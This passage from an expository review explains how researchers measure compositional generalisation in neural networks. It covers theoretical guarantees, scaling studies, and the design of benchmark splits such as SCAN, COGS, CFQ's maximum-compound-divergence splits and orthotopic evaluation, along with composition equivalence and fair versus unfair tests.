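Apart from a constant, the log-probability of an image is then a sum of one term for the bird and one for the background. The energies for a water bird on land equal those for a land bird on land, minus those for a land bird on water, plus those for a water bird on water. This is the calculation 5 − 2 + 4 again. Weighted sums like this one, with weights that total 1, can reach a set of combinations that the paper calls the discrete affine hull of the training set.

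Ordinary training cannot use this structure by itself, because it weights each group's loss by the group's training probability. A group missing from the training data has a weight of zero, and a classifier that learns the training distribution perfectly assigns it zero probability. The proposed method, compositional risk minimisation, first trains a classifier with additive energies to predict all the attributes together. It then replaces the groups' training frequencies with their test frequencies, or with equal ones if these are unknown, and calculates an adjustment for the missing groups from the training data.

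With one group removed from training, the method's average worst-group accuracy was 78.7% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA, well above group DRO. Without the calculated adjustment, those figures fell to 55.7% and 58.9%. On NICO++, a dataset with 360 groups, the method reached only 40.3%, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training.

The theory also shows how few combinations might be enough. If there are m attributes with d values each, and d is large, about 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen groups cover all dᵐ combinations with probability greater than 1 − 1/c. For ten attributes with ten values each and c = 10, the formula gives roughly 2,500 groups out of 10 billion, although ten values may be too few for the theorem to apply.

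The guarantee holds only within the affine hull, and Mahajan and colleagues prove that this restriction is necessary. The guarantee also requires additive energies. For example, if water birds swim on water but stand on land, and land birds always stand, then swimming depends jointly on the bird and the background. The sum of energies would wrongly predict that a water bird on land is swimming.

Ahuja and Mansouri study models that process sequences, including simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In one example, a model multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs fill a diamond in the middle of the unit square, so they include 0.9 with 0.5 but not 0.9 with 0.9. Compositional generalisation means also multiplying pairs from the corners of the square correctly. Length generalisation, which they treat separately, means handling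 sequences longer than any in training.

They prove that several kinds of model achieve both if the models have limited capacity and the training data are diverse enough. They explain that capacity matters because a model that can represent any function that ignores the order of its inputs can represent one that equals the right answer on the training region and the right answer plus a constant everywhere else. This function has no training error, for the same reason that the unrestricted interaction term above fits any three cells. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that ordinary training would find it.

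The theorems assume unlimited training data and a model class that contains the true function. The transformer results leave out softmax attention, the standard way transformers weigh the parts of their input. They also require training to cover every possible pair of tokens, the units of a sequence, so they guarantee generalisation only to new combinations of three or more tokens.

### How far does scale help?

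Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether standard feedforward networks can recombine what they learn, since these theorems might suggest that only specially designed networks can. They built families of artificial tasks, in which each task combined up to K of M modules. Each module was a matrix of weights, and a weighted sum of the chosen matrices defined a small network. The feedforward network received an input and a description of the task, and had to produce the same output as the small network. They trained it on some tasks and tested it on others.

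Performance on held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorise. With 16 modules and three components per task, R² on held-out tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six ways of describing a task, including sentences and worked examples.

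Performance depended on coverage, and it suffered when a module was missing from all the training tasks or when the support was disconnected. It dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were unusually common. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that without connected support, no learner in this setting is guaranteed to succeed, because different task families can produce identical training data.

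They also prove that a network can approximate such a task family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. This shows that a compact solution exists, but whether training is guaranteed to find it remains an open question. The experiments used synthetic tasks with one fixed rule for combining modules. Researchers mostly don't know the process underlying real data, so they can't check coverage in the same way. Coverage also varies in degree, and *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* measures how performance changes with it.

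In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two factors with three values each. Every value appeared with only one partner, as if all the squares were red and all the circles blue. Accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on unseen combinations after the researchers quadrupled the number of images without adding new combinations. Because the support was disconnected, the labels did not determine whether "red" meant the colour or the shape, and more images of the same kind could not resolve the ambiguity.

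Adding new combinations did help. Once training included more than 75% of the possible pairings, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of each model.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that two combinations per value can be enough for perfect generalisation if the network's internal features are already additive. The combinations must link all the values. For example, two separate two-by-two blocks in a four-by-four grid would not be enough, because they give every value two partners but leave the blocks unconnected. The networks in the experiments needed most of the grid, probably because additive features are hard to learn. These features emerged clearly only with diverse training data.

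### Ignoring a factor or using it

Many robustness methods try to make a model invariant to a nuisance factor such as style. In the number grid, invariance to b means that f(a, b) = u(a), so all cells in a row have the same value. The missing cell would then be 4, but the top row contains both 2 and 5, so the grid is not invariant to b. For sketches of dogs, the assumption is reasonable because the label in the photo column also applies in the sketch column.

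Invariance can also help with a style absent from training, if the new style is among the variations the model learned to ignore. The compositional theorems don't cover that case, because additivity can't determine v(b₃) without an example of b₃.

Recombining operations is a different problem because every operation affects the answer. For example, a model might apply two operations in order, each of which either sorts a string alphabetically or drops its first letter. It is trained on sort–sort, sort–drop and drop–drop, then tested on drop–sort. For the string "cba", sort–drop gives "bc" and drop–sort gives "ab".

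Suppose the instructions come in two fonts and the training method penalises the model for answering differently in each font. A model that returns "bc" for drop–sort in both fonts incurs no penalty, but its answer is wrong. Penalising differences across operations instead would be worse, because the model would have to give the same answer whichever operations the user requested.

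## How are tests of unseen combinations built?

An evaluator testing a model on unseen combinations has to decide which combinations to withhold from training and what to keep the same between training and test. If the test items are also longer than the training items, or use words that were rare in training, a low score could come from any of these differences. The main designs vary in how well they control for such extra differences.

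### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, the language of navigation commands described earlier, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. One of them is "jump opposite left and walk thrice", for which the correct output is

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Every command has exactly one right answer, and the rules that produce it are the same in training and testing. The splits differ only in which commands the network trains on. In *Generalization without systematicity*, the best network scored 99.8% on the random split, and a network trained on 4% of the commands still scored about 93% on new ones.

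In a harder split, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, alongside the full range of commands for "walk", "run" and "look". The test commands were longer ones containing "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network scored 1.2%. With "turn left" as the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3%. The action JUMP appears in the answer to only one training command, whereas LTURN also appears in the answers to others, such as "walk left". This probably explains the difference, because the network can learn from those other commands how LTURN is used.

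*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links the failure to the network's internal representation of the new verb, which did not resemble those of verbs it had already learned. Accuracy rose to 38.3% when training included eight different longer commands with "jump", and to 88.4% with 32. The score of 1.2% therefore reflects the difficulty of learning a word from a single context as well as of combining words. The split that withholds "around right" avoids this problem, because "around" and "right" each appear in many training commands.

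Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, objected more broadly that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was designed to test. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse.

COGS covers much more of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, ask a model to translate a sentence into a logical form, which is a formula that states who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the answer is

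\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counted from 0, and the asterisk marks "the". The hedgehog is the agent, which does the eating, and the cake is the theme, which gets eaten. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

This is one of 21 kinds of gap between the 24,155 training examples and the generalisation set, which has 1,000 sentences for each kind. Kim and Linzen trained three networks of about 10 million parameters from scratch. The networks scored 96–99% on an ordinary test set and 16–35% on the generalisation set. The SCAN and COGS scores describe small networks with no pretraining, so they are now of historical interest, but the two designs are still useful for seeing what a split controls.

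COGS keeps the rules of translation fixed but lets word frequencies change. When a gap depends on a particular word, that word normally appears in only one training example but in every test sentence for that gap. Raising the number of examples from one to 100 significantly improved all three networks, so part of the original failure came from the words being rare. A model must also match the expected formula exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the output format strongly affect scores.

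Eighteen of the 21 gaps are lexical, meaning the model must put a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three are structural, meaning the sentence structure itself is new. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in the training set but as subjects in the test. The networks scored at or near zero on the structural gaps. A model that got every lexical item right and every structural item wrong would still score 86% overall, so the total can hide a complete failure on structural generalisation.

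### Recombination and length

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates two abilities that SCAN and COGS both test. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, as in "jump twice". Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. SCAN tests productivity by training networks on commands that require at most 22 actions and testing them on commands that require 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8% on this split.

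A length test is partly a test of extrapolation, because length is a factor whose test values lie outside the training support. Longer commands also tend to contain new combinations. For example, the command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions. The network was trained on every word in it but never had to produce a 25th action, and no training command joins an "around" phrase with "twice" to an "opposite" phrase with "thrice". If the network gets this command wrong, the cause could be the length, the combination or both.

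To separate the causes of failure, the SCAN researchers kept the network from stopping before it had produced the right number of actions. The best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so much of the failure came from stopping at the wrong point. Even with this correction, accuracy fell from 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on those with 48.

COGS has a similar problem with nested phrases, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Training sentences have up to 2 levels of nesting, and test sentences have 3 to 12. In 90.3% of the errors on these test sentences, the network ended its output too early. Even on ordinary test sentences with familiar depths of nesting, the transformer's accuracy was only 13% when the answer was longer than 95 tokens, while LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, reached 68%. A low score on a length or depth test is therefore weak evidence that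 a model can't recombine what it knows, and evaluators should report it separately from scores on familiar lengths.

### Keeping the parts the same

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed distribution-based compositionality assessment, a way to split data so that the combinations differ greatly between the training and test sets while the parts hardly differ. They applied it to SCAN and to a new dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to translate each question into a database query.

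The method starts by breaking each example into atoms and compounds. An atom is one of the rules that generated the example. CFQ uses 443 rules and SCAN uses 38. A compound is a set of rules applied together, and because a program generated the data, it could record which rules it combined. The next step is to compare how often each atom and each compound occurs in training and in testing. If p_k is the share of item k in training and q_k its share in testing, the similarity of the two distributions is

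C_α = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

This equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no items in common. The two divergences are

Atom divergence: D_A = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms

Compound divergence: D_C = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds

With α = 0.5, training and test frequencies count equally. With α = 0.1, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. Suppose a compound makes up 1% of the training compounds and 10% of the test compounds. With α = 0.1, it adds 0.079 to the similarity, close to the 0.1 it would add if it made up 10% of both. With α = 0.5, it would add only 0.032. A compound that is absent from training adds nothing at either value of α.

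Keysers and colleagues illustrate the idea with four questions:

- Who directed Inception?
- Who produced Inception?
- Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?
- Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?

We can work out every even split of these questions by hand. Here the atoms are the two question patterns ("Who" and "Did"), the two verbs and the three names, and the compounds are all pairs of atoms that occur in the same question. The full method also uses larger compounds and gives them different weights.

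Suppose we train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and test on the other two. Each of the seven atoms occurs once in training and once in testing, so D_A = 0. Each side has nine pairs, and four of them occur on both sides: "Who" with Inception, "Did" with Nolan, "Did" with Goldfinger, and Nolan with Goldfinger. The similarity is 4 × 1/9, so D_C = 5/9, or about 0.56. The other two splits are worse in one important respect:

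| Training questions | Test questions | D_A | D_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "Who" and one "Did", with different verbs | The other two | 0 | 0.56 |
| Both with "direct" | Both with "produce" | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Both with "Who" | Both with "Did" | 0.71 | 1 |

The last split has the highest compound divergence, but its training set contains no "Did" questions and neither of the names Nolan and Goldfinger. If a model failed the test, we couldn't tell whether the new combinations or the new parts were responsible. The second split has a similar flaw, because the verb "produce" is missing from its training set. Keysers and colleagues require an atom divergence of at most 0.02, so only the first split qualifies.

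A large dataset has too many possible splits to check them all, so a greedy search is used instead. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, each time picking the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. At some steps it also removes examples, to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. Random choices during the search lead to different splits with similar divergences. The splits with the highest compound divergence (D_C) that the search can find are called maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. They reach a D_C of about 0.70 on CFQ and about 0.74 on SCAN.

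The random and MCD splits have training sets of the same size, about 96,000 examples for CFQ, and the networks train for the same number of steps. The accuracy gap was nevertheless very large:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

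These results also come from networks trained from scratch. Keysers and colleagues made splits with intermediate compound divergence too, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length explained only 11–22%.

The low atom divergence removes most of the shift in vocabulary and grammar that would otherwise come with the new combinations. The researchers also replaced names with placeholders so that a model's ability to recognise names would not affect its score. They recommend adjusting a model's settings on a random split, because adjusting them on data that resemble the test would leak information about the test combinations.

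MCD splits still leave a shift in length. The average training answer was 73–84% as long as the average test answer on CFQ, and 63–76% as long on SCAN. At a compound divergence of 0.7, some compounds also occur in both training and test, so an MCD score is not purely a score on unseen combinations. Kim and Linzen object that such a split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. COGS tests only combinations that never occur in training, which makes it easier to say what a model failed to do, but it doesn't match the frequencies of the parts between training and test.

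### How new is the combination?

The disjoint-support definition requires a test combination to be new but doesn't specify how much of it may be familiar. Camposampiero and colleagues specify this with a number, the compositional similarity index c. For each test item, we find the training item that matches it on the most task-relevant factors and count the matches. The index c is the lowest count that the split allows. With I task-relevant factors, c ranges from 0 to I.

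Their procedure for making a split, which they call orthotopic evaluation, has three steps:

1. For each task-relevant factor, choose a range of values to restrict, such as the largest sizes.
2. List every group of c + 1 factors.
3. For each group, move an example from training to the test if its values for all the factors in the group are restricted.

An example therefore goes into the test if at least c + 1 of its values are restricted. Suppose objects are small or large, red or blue, and cubes or balls, and we restrict "large", "blue" and "ball". The eight possible objects divide as follows:

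| c | Training objects | Test objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small red cube | The other seven |
| 1 | Small red cube, large red cube, small blue cube, small red ball | The four with two or three restricted values |
| 2 | All except the large blue ball | Large blue ball |
| 3 | All eight | New images of the same eight |

Camposampiero and colleagues describe these values as levels of difficulty. At c = 0 the test is extrapolation, because the model has never seen anything large, blue or ball-shaped. At c = I it is an ordinary in-distribution test. The values in between test compositional generalisation. At c = 2, training includes large red balls, so a model that has learned "large ball" as a single unit can still recognise a large blue ball. At c = 1, training includes no large balls, so the model has to recognise size and shape separately.

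The procedure also needs much less computing. Some earlier evaluations withheld combinations of two factors at a time and trained a new model for each pair, which takes 10 training runs for five factors and 45 for ten. Orthotopic evaluation restricts all the factors at once, so for a given c it needs one run per model regardless of the number of factors. But it withholds about 40% of the data instead of 10%. Accuracy was on average 11.6 percentage points lower than in the pairwise tests, and the model also had to get every factor right instead of just two.

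Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets, including over 3,600 for the pairwise comparison. No model succeeded at c = 0, though almost all were perfect in-distribution. Between those two cases, accuracy mostly rose with c. On dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, a standard network, ResNet-18, scored 0% at c = 0, 21% at c = 1, 87% at c = 2 and 98% at c = 3. The pattern also held on a dataset of real photographs when the researchers corrupted labels in 10% of the training examples and hid the labels of two factors.

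The zeros at c = 0 are expected. These models choose from a list of labels, and every test item has at least one label that never occurred in training. Nothing in training teaches a classifier to choose such a label, so the zeros are little evidence of how well the networks process images.

The rise in between had exceptions. On dSprites, a small Swin transformer fell from 79% at c = 2 to 50% at c = 3. On I-RAVEN, a dataset based on visual puzzles, some networks failed to learn even the training data at c = 2. The researchers attribute the effect of c entirely to the similarity between training and test items, because they kept the amount of training data roughly constant. But to withhold the same share of the data at a higher c, they had to restrict more values of each factor. At c = 3 on dSprites, the restricted range covered 28 of the 32 positions in each direction. The splits therefore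 differ in more than c, which may help explain the exceptions.

Camposampiero and colleagues point out that earlier papers used different values of c, which makes their results hard to compare. Schott and colleagues withheld one corner of the space in their composition split, which corresponds to c = I − 1, the easiest compositional setting. Other papers used c = 1, the hardest. If one paper reported ResNet-18's 98% on dSprites and another its 21%, a reader might conclude that the first had a better method, even though both used the same network and dataset. Matching c isn't always enough to make scores comparable, because the size, number and position of the withheld regions can also affect them.

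### Which answers compete?

The difficulty of a test also depends on which answers the model may give. Suppose a model is shown a picture of a blue elephant, a pair absent from training. If it can choose only among unseen pairs, it cannot wrongly answer "grey elephant", which was in training. In generalised zero-shot scoring, it chooses among both seen and unseen pairs, as it would in practical use. The closed-world and open-world tests described earlier both work this way. In the open-world version of the C-GQA dataset, *Feasibility with Language Models for Open-World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) counts 278,362 possible pairs, of which 5,592 occur in training.

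When seen and unseen pairs are both possible answers, the unseen pairs tend to score too low, because training raises the scores of seen pairs only. Given an image of a blue elephant, the model might score "grey elephant" at 3.1 and "blue elephant" at 2.8. Evaluators compensate by adding a constant, called a calibration bias, to the score of every unseen pair. A bias of 0.5 would correct this answer, but it could also turn some correct answers of "grey elephant" into errors.

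*WARM-CAT* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator varies the bias from −∞ to +∞ and records the accuracy on seen pairs, S, and on unseen pairs, U, at each value. Plotting U against S gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the trade-off. Papers also report the best harmonic mean along the curve:

HM = 2SU / (S + U)

The harmonic mean penalises imbalance. If S is 60% and U is 20%, the ordinary average is 40% but the harmonic mean is 30%. *DIFFCZSL* (2026) calls this the standard evaluation, and *CAMS* prioritises AUC as the most comprehensive measure.

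Papers normally also report the best unseen accuracy, which is calculated with the bias set to +∞ so that the model never predicts a seen pair. This figure is easy to misread because it appears in a table of generalised results but gives the accuracy when only unseen pairs are candidates.

A different weakness of the best harmonic mean is that finding it requires the test answers. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (2026), a paper on recognising actions in video, calls tuning the bias on test answers highly unrealistic. It instead chooses the bias on separate validation data and then applies it to the test. For models that write their answers as text, *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) notes that calibrated AUC does not directly apply, and reports plain accuracy on seen and unseen pairs instead.

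The word "unseen" can also cover pairs that contain a new attribute or object. *Structure-aware Prompt Adaptation from Seen to Unseen for Open-Vocabulary Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) gives separate scores for seen pairs, new pairs of familiar parts, and pairs in which the attribute, the object or both are new. Only the score for new pairs of familiar parts measures compositional generalisation.

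Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, compared the two kinds of scoring on computer-generated images. They fine-tuned two vision-language models, CLIP and ViLT, and Diffusion Classifier, which uses an image generator to classify images. The unseen combinations were those withheld from fine-tuning. In one task, each image showed two objects of different colours and shapes, and the model had to pick the label that correctly described one of them. In the other, it had to pick the correct spatial relation, such as "cube left sphere". The table gives the fine-tuned models' accuracy on unseen combinations.

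| Model | Objects, only unseen labels | Objects, seen and unseen labels | Relations, only unseen labels | Relations, seen and unseen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.2% | 23.4% | 94.1% | 34.8% |
| ViLT | 99.3% | 83.5% | 65.0% | 25.5% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 72.8% | 73.0% | 87.2% | 38.3% |

A preference for familiar labels may explain only part of CLIP's drop from 80.2% to 23.4%, because the generalised test also differed in other ways. In the object task, it offered five options instead of three, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 33% to 20%. Two of the five were hard negatives, which recombine the colours and shapes of the objects in the picture. For a yellow cube beside a cyan cone, they would be "yellow cone" and "cyan cube". A model that identifies the colours and shapes but not which belong together can easily choose one of these.

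Before fine-tuning could give any labels an advantage, CLIP's accuracy on images of the pairs later used for training was 85.3% in the easier test but 21.6% in the generalised one. The extra options and hard negatives are therefore enough to cause a large drop on their own. Fine-tuning raised the generalised score on those pairs to 75.4% but lowered the score on unseen pairs from 34.3% to 23.4%. Since the test format stayed the same, this change suggests that the model had come to favour the labels it was trained on.

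## When is an unseen combination really new to the model?

A test combination can be absent from the training data and still test something the model has already learned. Suppose a model learns to follow the instruction "sort the letters, then return the most common one". If the test reverses the two steps, the instruction is new but every answer stays the same, because sorting does not change which letter is most common. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model can recombine operations.

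### Composition equivalence

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, the researchers call two sequences of operations composition equivalent if they compute the same end-to-end function. Formally, F and F′ are equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. Sequences that are equivalent to one another form an equivalence class. The degree of shared equivalence in a test is

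δ = (number of test sequences that share a class with a training sequence) / (number of test sequences)

One of their examples uses three operations on strings. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most common letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. We can apply them to two words in all six orders:

| Order of operations | "banana" | "pepper" |
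|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |

The six sequences compute only two functions. If filter comes before mode, the result is the most common vowel. If mode comes before filter, the result is the most common letter when that letter is a vowel, and nothing otherwise. Suppose we train a model on the first five sequences and test it on the last. The last sequence is new to the model, but two of the training sequences give the same answer as it does for every string. If we used only strings like "banana", whose most common letter is a vowel, all six sequences would give the same answer.

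### Removing the equivalences

The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of two to six operations, drawn from two sets. One set had six random letter substitutions. Applying these in a different order nearly always produces a different overall substitution, and a check of every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings found no two that were equivalent. The other set had six string functions, including sort, filter and mode, and many sequences of these are equivalent. Direct models learned to give only the final output, while step-by-step models also learned to write out the result of each operation. The researchers trained the models on a random 80% of the sequences and tested them on the other 20%.

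With the substitutions, direct models scored 0% on the test sequences at every length from two to six. They were 90–100% accurate when a training sequence came with a new string, so they had learned the training sequences well. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same test, so the training data contained enough information about each substitution. A direct model with 12 layers instead of three did no better than the other direct models.

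The direct models' result reversed, to nearly perfect accuracy, when the researchers added an operation that returns its input unchanged and used it to pad every sequence to seven steps. With six substitutions and one do-nothing step, every function has seven versions, one for each place the do-nothing step can go. Padding therefore gave almost every test sequence an equivalent in the training data. In a random 80:20 split, the chance that a test sequence has none of its six equivalents in training is about 0.2⁶, or 0.006%.

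For the string functions, the researchers controlled the amount of sharing directly. They ran every pair of sequences on 1,000 strings and linked the pair if the outputs matched often enough. Sequences joined by a chain of links went into the same class. The table gives direct models' accuracy when none or all of the test sequences shared a class with a training sequence.

| Matching outputs needed for a link | Accuracy, none shared | Accuracy, all shared |
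|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The 1% threshold is the strictest because it counts even weak equivalences. At 95%, two sequences that agree on 90% of strings count as unrelated, so the "none shared" test still contains many near-copies of training sequences. Gemma 3-1B, a pretrained language model, showed the same rise in accuracy after fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed below 100% even with full sharing, partly because some classes had only four to six members, so the model had few examples to learn from.

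The string-function result is harder to interpret than the substitution result. In the researchers' examples, most sequences in a class end with the same few operations, so withholding a whole class also changes which operations end the training sequences. That change alone could lower accuracy.

### Module coverage

The researchers call each operation a module and measure how differently the training and test sequences use the modules. For sequences of length k, with T_j as the module in position j, the position-wise shift is

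D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

The pair-wise shift makes the same comparison for neighbouring modules, T and T′:

D_pair = KL(P_test(T, T′) ‖ P_train(T, T′))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the test distribution q from the training distribution p is KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and infinite when the test includes something that has zero probability in training.

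We can apply both formulas to the earlier model, which was trained on sort–sort, sort–drop and drop–drop and tested on drop–sort. "Drop" comes first in a third of the training sequences and all of the test sequences, so the divergence at the first position is log 3, or about 1.1. The same proportions hold for "sort" at the second position, so D_pos is also about 1.1. D_pair is infinite because "drop" never comes just before "sort" in training. Any unseen two-step sequence makes D_pair infinite, since the pair is the whole sequence, but a longer sequence can be new even when every neighbouring pair in it appeared in training.

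Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos increased, for both direct and step-by-step models. The step-by-step models had done very well on new sequences of the trained length, but their accuracy also fell when the number of real operations moved away from that length. Changing this number also changed which positions the do-nothing steps filled, and this increased both kinds of shift. In one version of the experiment, stronger shifts also cut the number of distinct sequences from 360 to 50, so the researchers compared the results with those from equally small sets without a shift. The effect on the string functions was smaller after this correction but still significant.

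Equivalences also affected step-by-step models. On the string functions, these models sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results and still reached the right final answer. This never happened with the substitutions, which had no equivalences. Final-answer accuracy can therefore overstate how often a model carries out the steps correctly.

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that on language tasks like SCAN, performance on new combinations dropped sharply when training coverage fell below a threshold, while network depth made little difference. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, studied models that translate questions into short programs. They predicted that a model would fail if the correct program contained a small group of connected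 symbols unlike any in training. The best version of this rule rated a solved item easier than a failed one 78–93% of the time, depending on the dataset. A rule based on program length did about as well as chance. The four models they fine-tuned also tended to fail on the same items, which suggests that difficulty depended more on the item and the training data than on the model.

### Equivalent programs

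The paper that reports the substitution experiment also tests whether equivalence matters outside artificial tasks, by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The test uses nine functions, each with six different implementations. Across conditions, the fine-tuning data included four of the six implementations for none, five or all nine of the functions, while the total amount of data stayed the same.

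Accuracy rose substantially as the fine-tuning data included implementations of more functions, but improved only slightly for functions that had none. The effect remained when random strings replaced the function names, so the model was not simply matching names to outputs. Accuracy improved on a few functions even without a shared implementation, perhaps because other programs in the data did something similar.

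This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial tasks. The implementations differed in length and structure, and some used different software libraries, so the researchers could not control coverage. They do not claim that equivalence was the only cause of the improvement. The artificial tasks apply operations one after another, and the researchers leave open whether the results extend to hierarchical structures, such as a clause inside another clause.

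### Should "unseen" mean a new function?

Most benchmarks define "unseen" syntactically, so a sequence counts as new if it did not appear in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* proposes a functional definition, in which a sequence is new only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. This would prevent a model from passing a test by reusing a function it had learned as a whole.

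However, the functional definition excludes some reasonable cases of recombination. Suppose someone has practised "mode, sort, filter" and now receives the instruction "sort, mode, filter". If they carry out each step in the new order, they have recombined what they know, even though the function is familiar. But we cannot tell from their answer whether they did this or recognised the function. The functional definition therefore works better as a rule about what counts as evidence of recombination than as a definition of it.

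Using an equivalence can also require some knowledge of the parts. To handle a new position for the do-nothing step, a direct model has to learn that the step changes nothing, at least in most positions. In the experiments, the model needed to see four or five of a function's seven versions before it could handle the others. This generalisation is limited, but it goes beyond looking up a memorised sequence.

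Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied a similar borderline case in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their models received three symbols. A random table converted the first two into a hidden value, and another table combined that value with the third symbol to give the answer. If two pairs of symbols produce the same hidden value, a model can learn that they are interchangeable from examples where they lead to the same answers. Accuracy on new combinations increased with the number of examples showing this. The models also developed similar internal representations for interchangeable pairs and used them to produce the answer. Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching, but a model that finds a reusable intermediate value and applies it in a new combination is arguably recombining what it learned.

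Examining a model's internal workings can help when scores are ambiguous. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, with the numbers given either directly or through variables. The models could handle unseen combinations of variables and numbers. The same component performed the addition for both kinds of input, which is more direct evidence of reuse than accuracy alone.

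The functional definition also treats novelty as all or nothing, although two functions can agree on some inputs. Each string in the string-function experiment had six different letters, so "mode" returned the alphabetically first one. On such strings, the two functions in the banana and pepper table agree at least 35% of the time, because the alphabetically first letter is a vowel that often. They are different functions under the formal definition, but the 1% threshold would put them in one class. The 4% score therefore applies to sequences whose outputs almost never match those of the training sequences, which is a harder test than the definition requires.

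A looser threshold causes the opposite problem. At 50%, each test sequence in the "none shared" condition computes a new function, but it may agree with a training sequence on almost half of all strings. A model could then reach the observed 28% by applying the closest function from training. To interpret such a score, we need to know how well that strategy would do.

### Fair and unfair tests

Even a combination that computes a new function can be a poor test if the training data don't determine the right answer. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare two tests from COGS. In the first, a name such as "Paula" appears only by itself in training, but the model must handle it in full sentences at test time. The second is the structural gap described earlier, in which phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects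 in training but subjects in the test. A small transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on the names and 0% on the phrases.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the test on names is fair because the model can infer from the training data that Paula is a name and where names may go. Paula's logical form has the same format as those of other names, and other names appear as both subjects and objects. But nothing in the training data shows that a phrase can describe a subject. A learner might reasonably conclude that it can't, since languages have such restrictions. English, for example, allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat".

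They tested this explanation on ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS, by taking away the evidence about names and adding some about phrases.

| Test | Change to the training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names as subjects | Paula's logical form resembles a verb's | 92% | 3% |
| Names as subjects | No name appears as a subject | 92% | 22% |
| Phrases describing subjects | Phrases with "beside" describe subjects | 4% | 87% |

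In the last row's training data, phrases with "in" and "on" still described only objects. The large improvement suggests that the model had lacked evidence about where phrases can go, rather than the ability to use that evidence. T5, a pretrained language model that had almost certainly read English sentences with phrases describing subjects, scored 76% after fine-tuning on the original training data.

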